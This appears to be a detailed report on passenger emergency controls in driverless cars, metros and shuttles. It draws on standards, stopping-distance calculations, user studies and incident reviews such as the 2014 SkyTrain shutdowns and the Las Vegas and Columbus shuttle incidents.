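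A more demanding idea, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners called for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them to account for its effects.

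On this account, neither being on board nor having a button amounts to control. A person may press the button by reflex, without understanding what the system can do. A robotaxi full of sleeping passengers can be under meaningful human control if its designers and operator meet both conditions. A passenger who got in two minutes ago and has never read the manual cannot meet the tracing condition on their behalf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft, but they add that designers must make such checks possible. A company that forbids passengers to test its controls has to do the checking itself.

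The tracking condition provides a better argument for passenger controls. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) divides the reasons an automated car should track into four kinds: moral (such as respecting regulations), strategic (such as going home), tactical (such as overtaking) and operational (such as steering). A passenger has little to contribute on overtaking or steering, but has more to contribute on where to go, and may be the only one who knows that the person in the next seat has stopped breathing. The vehicle can respond to that information only if it has a way to receive it.

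The theory does not settle what should happen when a passenger's reasons conflict with the safety of people outside the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons count. Methods for measuring whether a system meets the condition are also at an early stage. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measures of behaviour in a driving simulator, but its participants drove a partly automated car, so the results provide little evidence about passengers.

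Elish worries that when a complex system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled software that might have braked automatically.

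A passenger with a stop button could be blamed after a crash for not pressing it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) presented the public with a scenario in which Hank, the sole passenger in a self-driving car that is about to run over a man, can override the car but decides not to. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that people have held occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible even when they had no direct control, partly because people expected them to foresee harm. Removing the button might therefore reduce the blame passengers receive but not eliminate it.

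William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, thinks that a button for ending the ride may give a drunk passenger enough control to be legally liable for a crash. "The presence of the feature is what creates the risk," he said in Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*. Waymo replied that passengers would not take on responsibility for injury or damage that its vehicles cause. In *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, Widen and Wolf (2025) want manufacturers to treat legal risk to occupants as a design problem and legislators to protect people who merely had the ability to control the vehicle. Legislation is the better remedy, because removing the button would protect passengers from lawsuits but leave them without a way out of a burning car.

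The crumple-zone argument is much stronger against controls that ask for a passenger's approval. Elish notes that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking on the turn signal. A robotaxi could similarly display the message "Road may be flooded. Continue?" The passenger would then be responsible for the decision, despite knowing less than the company about how deep the water is and what the car can drive through.

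The hazards and the arguments about responsibility favour giving every passenger an emergency call, a pull-over request, an emergency stop, and a way to resume after an ordinary stop at the kerb. AVSC's "or both" is too weak, because a call and a stop deal with different dangers. The case for a stop is easiest to make in slow vehicles, where a false stop does the least harm. The cabin should have no steering wheel, or one that has no effect during a driverless ride. The operator should tell passengers plainly that they are never obliged to press anything.

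### Passengers who disagree or cannot decide

Suppose one of two passengers presses the emergency stop and the other immediately taps Cancel. The second passenger may be a father correcting his toddler's mistake, or an attacker who wants to keep the victim in a moving car. The software receives the same signals in both cases. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop, and suggested research into the danger that remains once the stop has begun.

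A workable rule would let any passenger stop the car but allow only staff to restart it after an emergency stop, once they have spoken to everyone on board. AVSC's definition already allows fleet staff to restart the vehicle. This rule would delay the father by a minute or two but take control of the trip away from the attacker. The attacker might instead stop the car himself on an empty road, so an emergency stop should automatically open a call to staff, who should treat it as urgently as any other emergency call.

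The rule needs an exception for a car that has stopped somewhere deadly, such as a railway line. Herrmann allows for this, suggesting that a system may end an intervention that is leading into danger. The ADS should then drive off the tracks without waiting for a conversation and announce over the cabin speakers why the car is moving.

Herrmann also argues that everyone affected by an intervention should be able to tell when it begins and ends, and who is in control. In a shared cabin, this means announcing that a passenger has asked for a stop and that staff are joining the call. The announcement should not identify the seat the request came from, because that could expose a victim to retaliation.

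Most disagreements between passengers are mild. For example, one friend may want to get out at the next corner while the other, who booked the car, wants to go home. The person who booked has a reasonable claim to choose the destination, but a guest should not need the account holder's permission to leave. Anyone on board should be able to ask the car to pull over, and the remaining passengers should be able to continue the trip afterward. In a shuttle shared by strangers, stopping for one carsick passenger may delay five others by a few minutes, but a short delay is acceptable if it keeps anyone from being trapped on board.

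Children can press a stop button long before they can judge traffic. With an adult present, the main risk is an accidental press. A child travelling alone is a harder problem, because the child may stop the car and then climb out into the road. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) argues that when someone who cannot travel alone has no companion, a driverless vehicle must make up for the absence, and that this requires changes to the whole automation system as well as to the cabin and its screens. For a child, this means someone has to notice distress, talk to the child, contact a parent and direct the car to a place where an adult can meet it. An operator that cannot do these things should not carry unaccompanied children, even if its cars have a good stop button.

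Drunk passengers are more likely to press the wrong button, but they may also need to stop more often because they are more likely to vomit or argue with their companions. Disabling the emergency stop on a Saturday night would therefore remove it when passengers may need it most. The operator can instead estimate *p* separately for late-night rides and adjust how the car responds to the button on fast roads, while keeping the immediate stop on slow streets.

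Drinking also does not make the passenger responsible for the driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to her decision to drink when she knew she would drive. This reasoning does not apply to a robotaxi passenger who drinks because she will not be driving.

A sleeping passenger cannot use any of these powers. If smoke fills the cabin, or a lone passenger collapses and cannot call out, a sensor or a member of staff watching the cabin has to detect it, and one of them must be able to stop the car or send help without waiting for the passenger to press a button.

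## Designing the emergency stop

Every passenger should have an emergency stop, but it is useful only if the car halts quickly and in a tolerable place. That depends on a series of small decisions. The passenger presses a control and the car confirms it. The car looks for a place out of traffic, stops there or in its lane, and switches on its hazard lights. It then stays still while staff talk to the passengers and decide when it may move again. Two American industry groups worked through this sequence in 2019 and 2020, and designers still rely on what they wrote.

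### The documents of 2019 and 2020

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium issued its two-page interim paper in June 2019. It recommended that a car first try to identify "an immediately-available stopping location" outside the active traffic lanes, chosen to keep risk and traffic disruption low. If there is none, the car should make a controlled stop in its current path or lane.

The Consortium worded most of the later steps more weakly. The stop "could" include switching on the hazard lamps and waiting for permission to move, for example from the fleet operator. The car "could" also warn passengers about vehicles passing nearby. But if the car may stand indefinitely, it "should" have a way of holding still that works without power.

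The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) defined an emergency stop as a feature that lets a passenger "send a command to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop" because of an emergency the passenger perceives. Fleet staff may restart the vehicle once the stop is complete. AVSC also wanted emergency controls to be noticeably different from controls for ordinary interruptions, such as stopping to pick up a friend. According to AVSC's catalogue entry, the best practice published on 30 June 2020 covers how passengers set off the emergency controls, communication with passengers and fleet staff, what happens after the stop, and precautions against some foreseeable misuse.

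Both groups let the passenger judge what counts as an emergency. Someone who smells burning and presses the button has therefore used it properly, even if the smell came from a restaurant and the stop was a false one.

The groups differ on where the car should stop. In SelfDrivingCars360's *New Ideas Presented To Keep Passengers In Robocars From Panicking*, Edward Straub, AVSC's director, declined to choose between the lane and the roadside. He thought it was too early in the technology's development to specify, but said "it will stop". The Consortium's older paper is more useful on this point, although it never defines "immediately available" in seconds or metres. It also leaves open whether a passenger may cancel a stop and which deterrents against misuse work best.

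Later work has not filled these gaps. AVSC's news list, which runs to May 2024, includes a revision of its guidance for first responders but not of its guidance on passenger stops. When Anderson, Klauer and colleagues built a prototype cabin for the US road safety regulator, they still used AVSC's definition of the emergency stop (*Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

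### The first second

The Consortium asked for immediate feedback when a passenger presses the emergency stop, either by slowing the car or by telling the passenger that it is about to stop. Slowing is the better choice because a passenger can feel it without seeing the screen or understanding the language, and it also begins the stop. The car should also give a spoken message, because it may slow down for many other reasons.

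Each seat in Anderson and colleagues' prototype had a tablet with a physical stop button beside it. Passengers can probably reach the button with their seat belts on, an advantage the researchers do not discuss. A person who has to unbuckle and lean across the cabin to press a button will be out of position when the car brakes.

The prototype's button was labelled "Request Stop", although it made an emergency stop. In Tesla's Cybercab, the button marked "Stop" only requests a pull-over. Both labels mislead passengers about what the button does.

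A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) and a time of *v*/*a*. Any delay between the press and the braking adds to that distance. The middle column of the table uses *a* = 4 m/s², the limit in EU rules.

| Speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² | Added by each second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m, 4.2 s | 9 m, 2.1 s | 6 m, 1.4 s | 8 m |
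| 50 km/h | 48 m, 6.9 s | 24 m, 3.5 s | 16 m, 2.3 s | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 193 m, 13.9 s | 96 m, 6.9 s | 64 m, 4.6 s | 28 m |

At 50 km/h, a two-second delay adds 28 m to the stopping distance, more than the braking distance at 4 m/s². A designer who wants a shorter stop should therefore try to reduce the delay before trying stronger brakes.

### How hard to brake

Braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² saves only 8 m and about a second at 50 km/h. That second is unlikely to make much difference to a passenger escaping smoke or an attacker, and the extra force can injure people.

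The best recent evidence of such injuries comes from test drivers. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. The figures come from US workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* draws on the same data and lists 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking, at Transdev, which employs testers for Waymo.

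The figures show that hard braking can injure someone whose job is to watch for it, even without a crash. A passenger who is asleep or looking at a phone has less chance to brace. Neither account gives the braking rates or the miles driven, so the figures cannot show what rate is safe or how often injuries occur.

Passengers may also be unbelted. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which only 57% of adult passengers said they buckled up in ride-hailing vehicles. Their own prototype would not set off until everyone had fastened a belt, but passengers may unbuckle in an emergency to help a friend who has collapsed or get away from an attacker. In a cabin where two rows face each other, an unbelted passenger may be thrown into the person opposite.

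Hard braking can also make a later collision worse. Toyota's *Passenger Response to Abrupt Evasive Maneuvers* describes tests with 87 volunteers who did not know the study's purpose. The researchers were concerned that an abrupt manoeuvre can shift people's posture just before a crash, changing how well belts and airbags protect them.

The driver behind has to stop too. Suppose a car is following one second behind a robotaxi at 100 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the driver must brake at about 4.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver needs about 7.7 m/s², which a wet road may not allow.

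A sensible design would limit deceleration to 4 m/s² when only the passenger has requested the stop. The ADS should still be able to brake harder or steer if it detects an obstacle. The Consortium expected the vehicle to keep monitoring its surroundings throughout the stop.

### Choosing where to stop

The car needs a time limit for finding a place out of traffic. One workable rule is for it to brake gently from the moment of the press, search for up to three seconds, and then brake to a full stop if it has found nowhere. At 50 km/h, three seconds of braking at 2 m/s² slows the car to 28 km/h. If the ADS then brakes at 4 m/s², the car stops five seconds after the press, having travelled about 40 m. Braking at 4 m/s² from the start would have taken 24 m and 3.5 seconds. The search therefore adds 16 m and 1.5 seconds, during which the brake lights give the traffic behind some warning.

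The ADS can make better use of the three seconds if it starts looking for places where it could stop before anyone presses the button. It can keep a list of these places and update it as the car moves. Waymo already combines stored maps with live data on free kerb space when it chooses where to pull over.

A car that spends 20 seconds looking for a place to stop at the kerb, at a steady 50 km/h, covers about 280 m before it starts to brake. The passenger feels no change during that time. A frightened passenger may conclude that the stop request was rejected, and start pressing everything in reach or pulling at the door.

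Such a search is acceptable for a pull-over request, but the best speed depends on whether the ADS has already identified a place to stop. If it has identified a free space 300 m ahead, it should maintain its speed, because it can stop there in about 24 seconds, compared with about 52 seconds if it slows to 20 km/h. If it hasn't identified a space, it should slow down. At 20 km/h the car covers only about 130 m in the same 20 seconds, the passenger can feel that it has responded, and the final stop takes 4 m.

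The UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) recommends that a burning taxi stop somewhere passengers can get out without stepping into traffic or flood water. That is the right aim, but it doesn't justify a long search when there is smoke in the cabin. Once the three seconds have passed, the car should keep moving only to avoid stopping somewhere plainly worse, such as on a level crossing or in a tunnel with an exit just ahead.

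### What the car should say meanwhile

The Department for Transport suggests a message for a taxi that has missed its stop: "Approaching an alternative stopping point in 200 metres." At 50 km/h, that is 14 seconds away. A countdown in seconds would probably work better in an emergency, since a passenger who cannot see out has no way to judge 200 metres.

Anderson and colleagues kept their screen messages to seven words or fewer and paired every safety-critical one with a sound. The messages below follow both rules and are written for a car that drives on the right.

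| Moment | Spoken message | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the press | "Stopping now." | Stopping now |
| The ADS has chosen a place | "Pulling in on the right in five seconds." | Pulling in on the right: 5 |
| There is no place within reach | "Stopping in this lane. Keep your belt on." | Stopping here. Keep belt on |
| The chosen place is blocked | "That place is blocked. Stopping here." | Place blocked. Stopping here |
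| The car is standing in a lane | "The car has stopped. Traffic is passing on the left. Staff are joining by phone." | Stopped. Traffic on the left |
| Nobody has answered after ten seconds | "Still calling. The car will stay here. You can also call 911." | Still calling. Car will stay here |
| A pull-over request has taken ten seconds | "Still looking for a place. To stop right here, press the red button." | Still looking. Red button stops here |

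The last message matters because a passenger who has asked for a pull-over may not know that a faster stop exists, or the situation may become urgent while the car is looking for a place to stop. The car should give a countdown only once the ADS has chosen a place. If the car shows five seconds and takes fifteen, the passenger has good reason to disbelieve the next message.

Messages during ordinary driving might prevent some presses. Straub told SelfDrivingCars360 that passengers are more at ease when they know what the car has detected and what it is about to do. *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in Seoul. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a driver sat behind an opaque partition. The 21 people in the first round rode for about an hour and pressed a clicker on a phone whenever they felt anxious.

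The leading triggers of anxiety included other vehicles cutting in, turns and pedestrians, all normal in city traffic. The car also had a display that warned of an accident ahead and offered one button to halt the car and another to call the control centre. That warning was also among the top ten triggers. For the second round, the researchers added new features, including reassuring messages in congested traffic, and found that these reduced anxiety. Only seven people took part in that round, so the result is encouraging but weak. The first round suggests that a danger warning should include what the car will do about the danger.

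In another study with a hidden driver, Brandebusemeyer exposed 37 passengers to abrupt braking and an unexpected detour. Of these passengers, 19 received an error notice and an explanation during the event or shortly afterwards. This design would suit a larger test of stop messages.

### Once the car has stopped

On most cars, hazard lights use the same lamps as the turn signals, so switching them on too early hides the signal that the car is pulling in. A car heading for the kerb should signal right and switch to hazard lights when it stops, but a car stopping in its lane should turn them on as soon as it starts to brake.

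The ADS can first hold the car still with the ordinary brakes, but these may need power to keep up their pressure. A parking brake that locks mechanically will hold the car after the battery has failed, which satisfies the Consortium's recommendation. The car should apply it before the doors open, particularly on a slope. Recovery crews need a way to release the brake when the car has no power, or the car will block the lane until someone can lift it.

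When the car warns passengers about passing traffic, it should tell them which side is safe to get out on, because "Be careful" doesn't help them choose a door. In the middle lane of a motorway neither side is safe, and the car should tell them so. The Department for Transport wants the doors to unlock as soon as a burning vehicle stops. The car can do that and still warn passengers, but keeping the doors locked until the traffic clears could be fatal.

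The staff member who answers the automatic call should already see the car's position, its lane and the view inside the cabin. The most useful first question is probably "Are you in danger inside the car?", because the answer shows whether the passenger needs to get out or be driven on. Straub's examples of perceived emergencies in SelfDrivingCars360 include a medical condition, an anxiety attack, and wanting to help somebody outside. For a passenger having an anxiety attack in a live traffic lane, a short drive to the nearest shoulder is usually best, and the conversation can continue there. A passenger whose companion has a knife needs the doors opened and the police called.

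### Cancelling and moving off

Cancelling matters mainly on fast roads, where the car takes longer to stop. From 50 km/h it stops in 3.5 seconds, so a passenger barely has time to realise the mistake and find a Cancel button. From 100 km/h it takes seven seconds. If the passenger cancels after one second, the car has slowed only to about 86 km/h and can easily rejoin the traffic. If the passenger waits until the car has stopped, it has to accelerate from a standstill in front of motorway traffic.

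On a slow street, where a false stop does little harm, the simplest policy is to offer no Cancel button and let staff release the car after a short conversation. On a fast road, cancelling should turn the emergency stop into a pull-over at the next refuge, with staff still on the call. A passenger who pressed the button by accident can then avoid being stopped in a live lane, and an attacker who taps Cancel can keep the car moving only as far as that refuge. If anybody presses the stop a second time, the car should stop and ignore further attempts to cancel.

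AVSC's definition does not set out what staff must check before they restart the car. They should at least confirm that the doors are closed, nobody is standing close to the car, everyone on board is wearing a seat belt, and the person who asked for the stop agrees to continue. That person may be afraid to speak in front of the others, so staff need to look at the cabin as well as listen.

Restarting on a timer after an emergency stop would be dangerous, because a silent passenger may have collapsed. *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle Rides* describes test rides in which a shuttle stopped and announced a fault. If passengers had neither called the control room nor left after two minutes, the shuttle repeated the announcement every 30 seconds. After about six minutes it drove on with whoever remained, which is reasonable when the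 fault is staged. After a real emergency stop, if nobody at the operator can be reached, the car should stay where it is and the operator should send a crew.

### What passengers do with a stop button

Some passengers press an emergency button just to see what it does. *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* reports a study in which 119 people rode an automated shuttle in mixed traffic in Berlin, with a steward hidden among the passengers. Researchers interviewed them during the ride and gave them a questionnaire afterwards. Passengers pressed the button to test the shuttle's behaviour on 28 of 62 test rides (45%). They also mentioned pressing it when explaining how safe they felt.

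People in a study of a slow shuttle probably press the button more readily than commuters in a robotaxi would. But even at a much lower rate, unnecessary presses would far outnumber those made in real emergencies. Suppose, using invented figures, that passengers test the button on 1% of rides and have a real emergency on one ride in 10,000. Only about 1% of presses would then be justified, which is below the 5% at which, in the earlier calculation, an immediate stop becomes worthwhile on a slow street.

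Letting passengers try the button while the car is parked might reduce test presses on the road. Before the ride starts, pressing the button could make it light up and play the message "During the ride, this stops the car." Passengers could satisfy their curiosity without stopping traffic, and learn where the button is. Nobody has shown that this works, but it would be easy to try.

Other studies show more about what passengers want than about how well they use a stop. In a study for the Department for Transport, researchers put 91 people, including ten children, through emergencies in a virtual self-driving taxi. Each person experienced three of six scenarios, which lasted 10 to 15 seconds and were repeated as needed. Participants described what they would do, but the researchers did not time them doing it. In the fire scenario, participants wondered how to stop the car and where the button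 was. The researchers recommended a textured or raised button near the seat, with lights around it, and a voice command as an alternative.

Anderson and colleagues used real vehicles with real stop buttons. They took 42 people around a closed track in a human-driven car and two vehicles without driving controls, at no more than 20 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 10 m. The researchers measured seat-belt use and seating choices, but not how people used the stop button. Afterwards, 24% of participants were unsure whether they would feel safe at higher speeds or among other traffic, where pressing a stop button is both more tempting and more dangerous.

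Counting how often passengers press the button would understate its value. *EMMI* (2022), a paper on building trust in automated driving, cites research in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, even if they never did. A button can have that effect only if passengers know it is there.

### Guards against misuse

The Consortium distinguished misuse, which comes from a poor understanding of the system, from abuse, in which someone deliberately defeats a safety measure. It suggested warning labels, a control that needs two movements, and careful placement, and it mentioned penalties like those for misusing emergency stops on trains. The table shows the delay each safeguard could add, based on assumptions rather than measurements.

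| Guard | What it mainly prevents | Assumed delay | Extra distance at 50 and 100 km/h | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinged cover | Leaning on the button, stray bags | 1 s | 14 m, 28 m | Passengers may think the button is only for staff |
| Two movements, such as twist and push | Accidental presses, small children | 1 s | 14 m, 28 m | Excludes some riders with a weak grip |
| Holding the button down | Brief knocks | 2 s | 28 m, 56 m | A passenger may let go too soon |
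| Out-of-the-way position | Casual use | 3 s, or never found | 42 m, 83 m, or no stop | Missed stops that nobody records |
| Warning label | Misunderstanding | None to 2 s | Up to 28 m, 56 m | Useless to those who cannot read it |
| Penalty | Pranks | Unknown hesitation | Unknown | Discourages people who are unsure |

Hiding the control is the worst of these design mistakes. Deng and He found that the SOS button in Pony.ai's robotaxis was in an inconspicuous spot above the front passenger seat, and that nothing in the vehicle explained it. One passenger they interviewed had looked for such a button in a robotaxi and couldn't find one. "There's no introduction at all about what to do in an emergency," the passenger said.

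Penalties work best against abuse. A fine may deter a teenager who wants to annoy the traffic behind, but it cannot deter a passenger who misunderstands the situation and believes that pressing the emergency stop is correct. It can also make a frightened passenger hesitate over whether a threat is serious enough. An operator that uses penalties should reserve them for repeated, deliberate abuse and tell passengers that it never charges for an honest mistake.

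If an operator requires passengers to hold the stop button down, the car can start braking gently at first contact. Suppose the passenger must hold the button for two seconds, and the car brakes at 2 m/s² during the hold and 4 m/s² after it. From 50 km/h, the car stops in 36 m, compared with 52 m if it waits the two seconds before braking. A passenger who knocks the button by accident causes only a brief slowdown.

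A good default for the emergency stop is a large physical button at every seat, within reach of a belted passenger and set into a shallow recess with a raised rim. The recess prevents elbows and handbags from pressing the button by accident, while a single push still triggers the stop immediately.

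## Passenger alarms on driverless trains and shuttles

The emergency stop in a car should always stop the car. Railways give passengers an equally simple control, usually a handle on the wall, but a train may run on for a minute or more after someone pulls it, because stopping carries different risks on a railway. Another driver may run into a car that has stopped in its lane, but the people inside can usually open a door and walk away. On a metro line, signalling keeps the next train at a distance, so a stopped train is fairly safe from collisions, but its passengers may be hundreds of metres from an exit and next to electrified rails.

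### Following an alarm on a driverless metro

Railways grade automation by how much work is left to staff on board. At grade of automation 4, also called unattended train operation, the train carries no staff, and a control centre deals with whatever the automatic system cannot handle. Paris's line 14, the Copenhagen Metro and Vancouver's SkyTrain work this way. At grade 3, a member of staff travels on the train but does not normally drive it, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. If a passenger collapses on a grade 3 train, the attendant may be able to help in person, whereas responders have to meet an unattended train.

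The European standard EN 16334-2, in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, covers passenger alarms on metros, trams and light rail. On a driverless train, the alarm must reach the on-board transmission equipment within two seconds, and that equipment sends it to the control centre. The alarm point must have a microphone and a loudspeaker so that staff can talk to the passenger who raised the alarm. Under the operator's rules, the train may then stop, keep moving subject to conditions, or go on to a safe place. If a passenger has collapsed, the next station is normally the best place to stop, because an ambulance crew can reach them there.

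The next station is rarely far away. SkyTrain's Expo and Millennium lines had 33 stations on 49 km of route in 2014, or about one every 1.5 km, according to McNeil Management Services' *Independent review* (2014). A train at 60 km/h covers that distance in 90 seconds. That is a long time for a passenger under attack, but staff can use that time to send police to the platform. Stopping in a tunnel would shut the victim in with the attacker for longer.

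### When the train brakes at once

EU law sets exact times for passenger alarms on mainline trains. Under a 2014 regulation, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2025), the effect of the alarm depends on where the train is.

| Situation | What the alarm does | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing at a platform or leaving one | Applies the brakes at once and brings the train to a complete stop | Release the brakes, but only after the train has stopped |
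| Anywhere else | Alerts the driver. The train starts to brake after 10 seconds, give or take one, unless the driver acknowledges the alarm | Acknowledge and drive on, or override the braking at any time |
| Alarm system switched off or broken | Applies the brakes at once | See a permanent warning in the cab that the system is not working |

These times apply to trains with a driver. EN 16334-2 covers driverless trains and brake requests in separate clauses, so a metro designer should not assume that control staff also have ten seconds.

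The strict rule at platforms makes sense because a stop there does the most good and the least harm. It can protect a passenger whose hand or coat is caught in the door as the train pulls out, and everyone else can step onto the platform. The EU rules treat an alarm that fails to stop a departing train as capable of killing or severely injuring someone.

A train also needs to determine when it has left the platform. EN 16334-1, the mainline standard in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, treats a train that cannot detect the platform directly as having left after about 100 m or about 16 seconds. A passenger who pulls the handle ten seconds after departure therefore stops the train, while one who pulls it at 20 seconds only alerts the driver. The handle changes from a command to a request, much like the door lever in Tesla's Cybercab. The railways at least publish when this change happens,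 though few passengers are likely to know it.

Ten seconds would be a long delay in a car. At 100 km/h, the train covers 280 m before it begins to brake. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², an assumed figure for ordinary service braking, it needs another 28 seconds and 390 m to stop. The delay gives the driver time to avoid stopping on a viaduct or in a tunnel. If the driver does nothing, the train still stops.

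Under EN 16334-1, the passenger gets a response within one second. The handle locks in its new position, a light flashes and a sound plays. When the driver acknowledges the alarm, the sound stops and the light turns steady, so the passenger can tell that a person has noticed. Under EU rules, passengers cannot cancel the alarm, and only the crew can reset it.

EN 16334-2 also requires that the alarm fail to request braking less than once per 100,000 hours. A train running 20 hours a day would take about 14 years to reach that total. A fleet of 58 such trains would be close to the limit with about four failures a year. The standard allows for stricter limits on driverless trains, where no staff are on board to notice the fault.

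### Stopping between stations

Smoke is the clearest reason for a train to continue to a station before stopping. If a burning train stops in a tunnel, passengers have to walk out through the smoke along a narrow path, and firefighters have to walk in. A station has wide exits and room for crews to work. The EU rules therefore include requirements for keeping a train's motors available during a fire on board. The train should not continue if the track ahead is blocked or if it is dragging someone, and it cannot continue if the fire has disabled the motors.

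A stop between stations can go badly even without a fire. At 4:38 pm on 17 July 2014, a SkyTrain control computer failed and every train in its part of the network stopped. It was over 20°C outside, and the older trains had no air conditioning. After about 30 minutes, passengers began leaving some of the trains and walking along the track.

According to McNeil Management Services, the control centre received signals that doors had opened but had no cameras to show whether anybody had got out. Staff had to assume that people were on the track, so they cut the power there, which also stopped the ventilation on every train in the section, including trains whose passengers had stayed inside. Some of those passengers waited nearly two hours. The first attendant reached a train after 24 minutes, but a rule allowed staff to drive only one train at a time by hand.

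Four days later, an electrician using an uninsulated screwdriver knocked out the control room's phones, radio, cameras and public address system. The trains were still running, but staff assumed they had stopped. To restore the equipment, staff reset a power panel, which cut off the train control computers and stopped every train on the two lines. If they had known the trains were moving, they could have used a procedure that brings all of them to stations first. Passenger alarms also no longer reached the control centre.

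Passengers forced open doors on several trains. Some of the doors then would not close, and attendants could not drive those trains away until crews had repaired the doors. Officials estimated that service would otherwise have resumed 90 minutes to two hours sooner, according to *Human error blamed for second SkyTrain shutdown*. McNeil Management Services found that nobody had been hurt on either day. Walking out was an understandable choice for someone in a hot carriage with no information, but it made matters worse for people on other trains. A passenger in a wheelchair may not have been able to leave.

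An operator cannot solve this problem by locking everyone in. The EU's mainline rules require every door to have an emergency release that passengers can use when the train is moving at less than 10 km/h. The release may also work at any speed if operating it takes at least two separate actions. If battery-powered fans take over after a power failure, the rules also require carbon dioxide to stay below 10,000 parts per million for at least 30 minutes. SkyTrain's passengers waited about that long before they began to leave.

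SkyTrain responded by making announcements as soon as a delay begins and every two or three minutes after that. It also began changing its rules so that staff could drive several trains at once. McNeil Management Services made 20 recommendations, including lights along the walkway and software that lets trains restart automatically. It also suggested that staff reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes. That target is sensible because it leaves ten minutes before passengers are likely to start walking.

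The review also gives figures on false alarms from the sensors that detect objects on the track at stations, but not from passengers' handles. After SkyTrain made these sensors more sensitive, alarms rose from 275–300 a month to about 450, and the emergency stops they caused rose from almost 125 to almost 275. Most of the alarms were false, and each usually took 3 to 15 minutes to clear. McNeil Management Services feared that staff were starting to assume the alarms were false. Passenger alarms could have the same effect on control room staff. Passengers in the Berlin shuttle study often pressed the emergency button just to test it, and if most calls are tests, staff may be slow to answer a frightened passenger.

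### Shuttles with an attendant

Low-speed automated shuttles follow a fixed route, like trams, but share the road with cars and lorries. The Navya shuttle that began carrying passengers in Las Vegas in November 2017 had 11 seats, standing room for four, and no steering wheel or pedals. Two emergency stop buttons on the wall could turn off the motor, apply three kinds of brake and switch on the hazard lights.

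On a driverless shuttle's first day with passengers, a lorry reversed towards it. The shuttle slowed automatically, and the attendant pressed a stop button when it was almost stationary and about 3 m from the lorry. The attendant and passengers waved at the lorry driver, who kept reversing and hit the shuttle 11 seconds after it had stopped, according to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019). Nobody was hurt.

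The shuttle needed to move out of the lorry's way, which the stop button could not make it do. The attendant could have driven the shuttle with a hand-held controller, but it was in a closed storage space. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the lorry driver's manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that the accident happened partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, the operator, then told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout the trip. Staff at Navya's control centre in France could monitor the shuttle but did not drive it remotely, because the network delay would have made that unsafe. On a shuttle without an attendant, passengers could only have tried to signal to the lorry driver.

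On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle on the Linden LEAP service in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly at 7.1 mph, though nobody had pressed a button. One of its two passengers, a 44-year-old woman, fell from her seat and went to hospital with minor injuries. The stop also threw the attendant off his feet, according to Duncan's *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (2020). EasyMile traced the stop to a slight steering deviation that had broken one of the shuttle's internal safety rules, according to *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), by the city's innovation programme, Smart Columbus.

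The attendant then restarted the shuttle to clear the road. Duncan quotes a passenger who told the attendant not to and asked, "Why are we moving?" She had no control that could keep the shuttle stopped. After an independent review, Smart Columbus told attendants to limit moving a vehicle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police instructed them to, and to move it only in manual mode. They also had to explain to passengers what would happen next.

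On 25 February, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, stopped 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In May, the agency set conditions for lifting the suspension. The changes included seat belts on every vehicle, an audio warning about sudden stops, more signs, further training and monitoring for attendants, and a different manual remote control, according to Smart Columbus (2020). EasyMile defended the shuttle's sudden stop as the safest response and said that subways and trams braked more abruptly, Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported. The city expected adjustments to reduce sudden stops but "not entirely prevent" them, according to Smart Columbus (2020).

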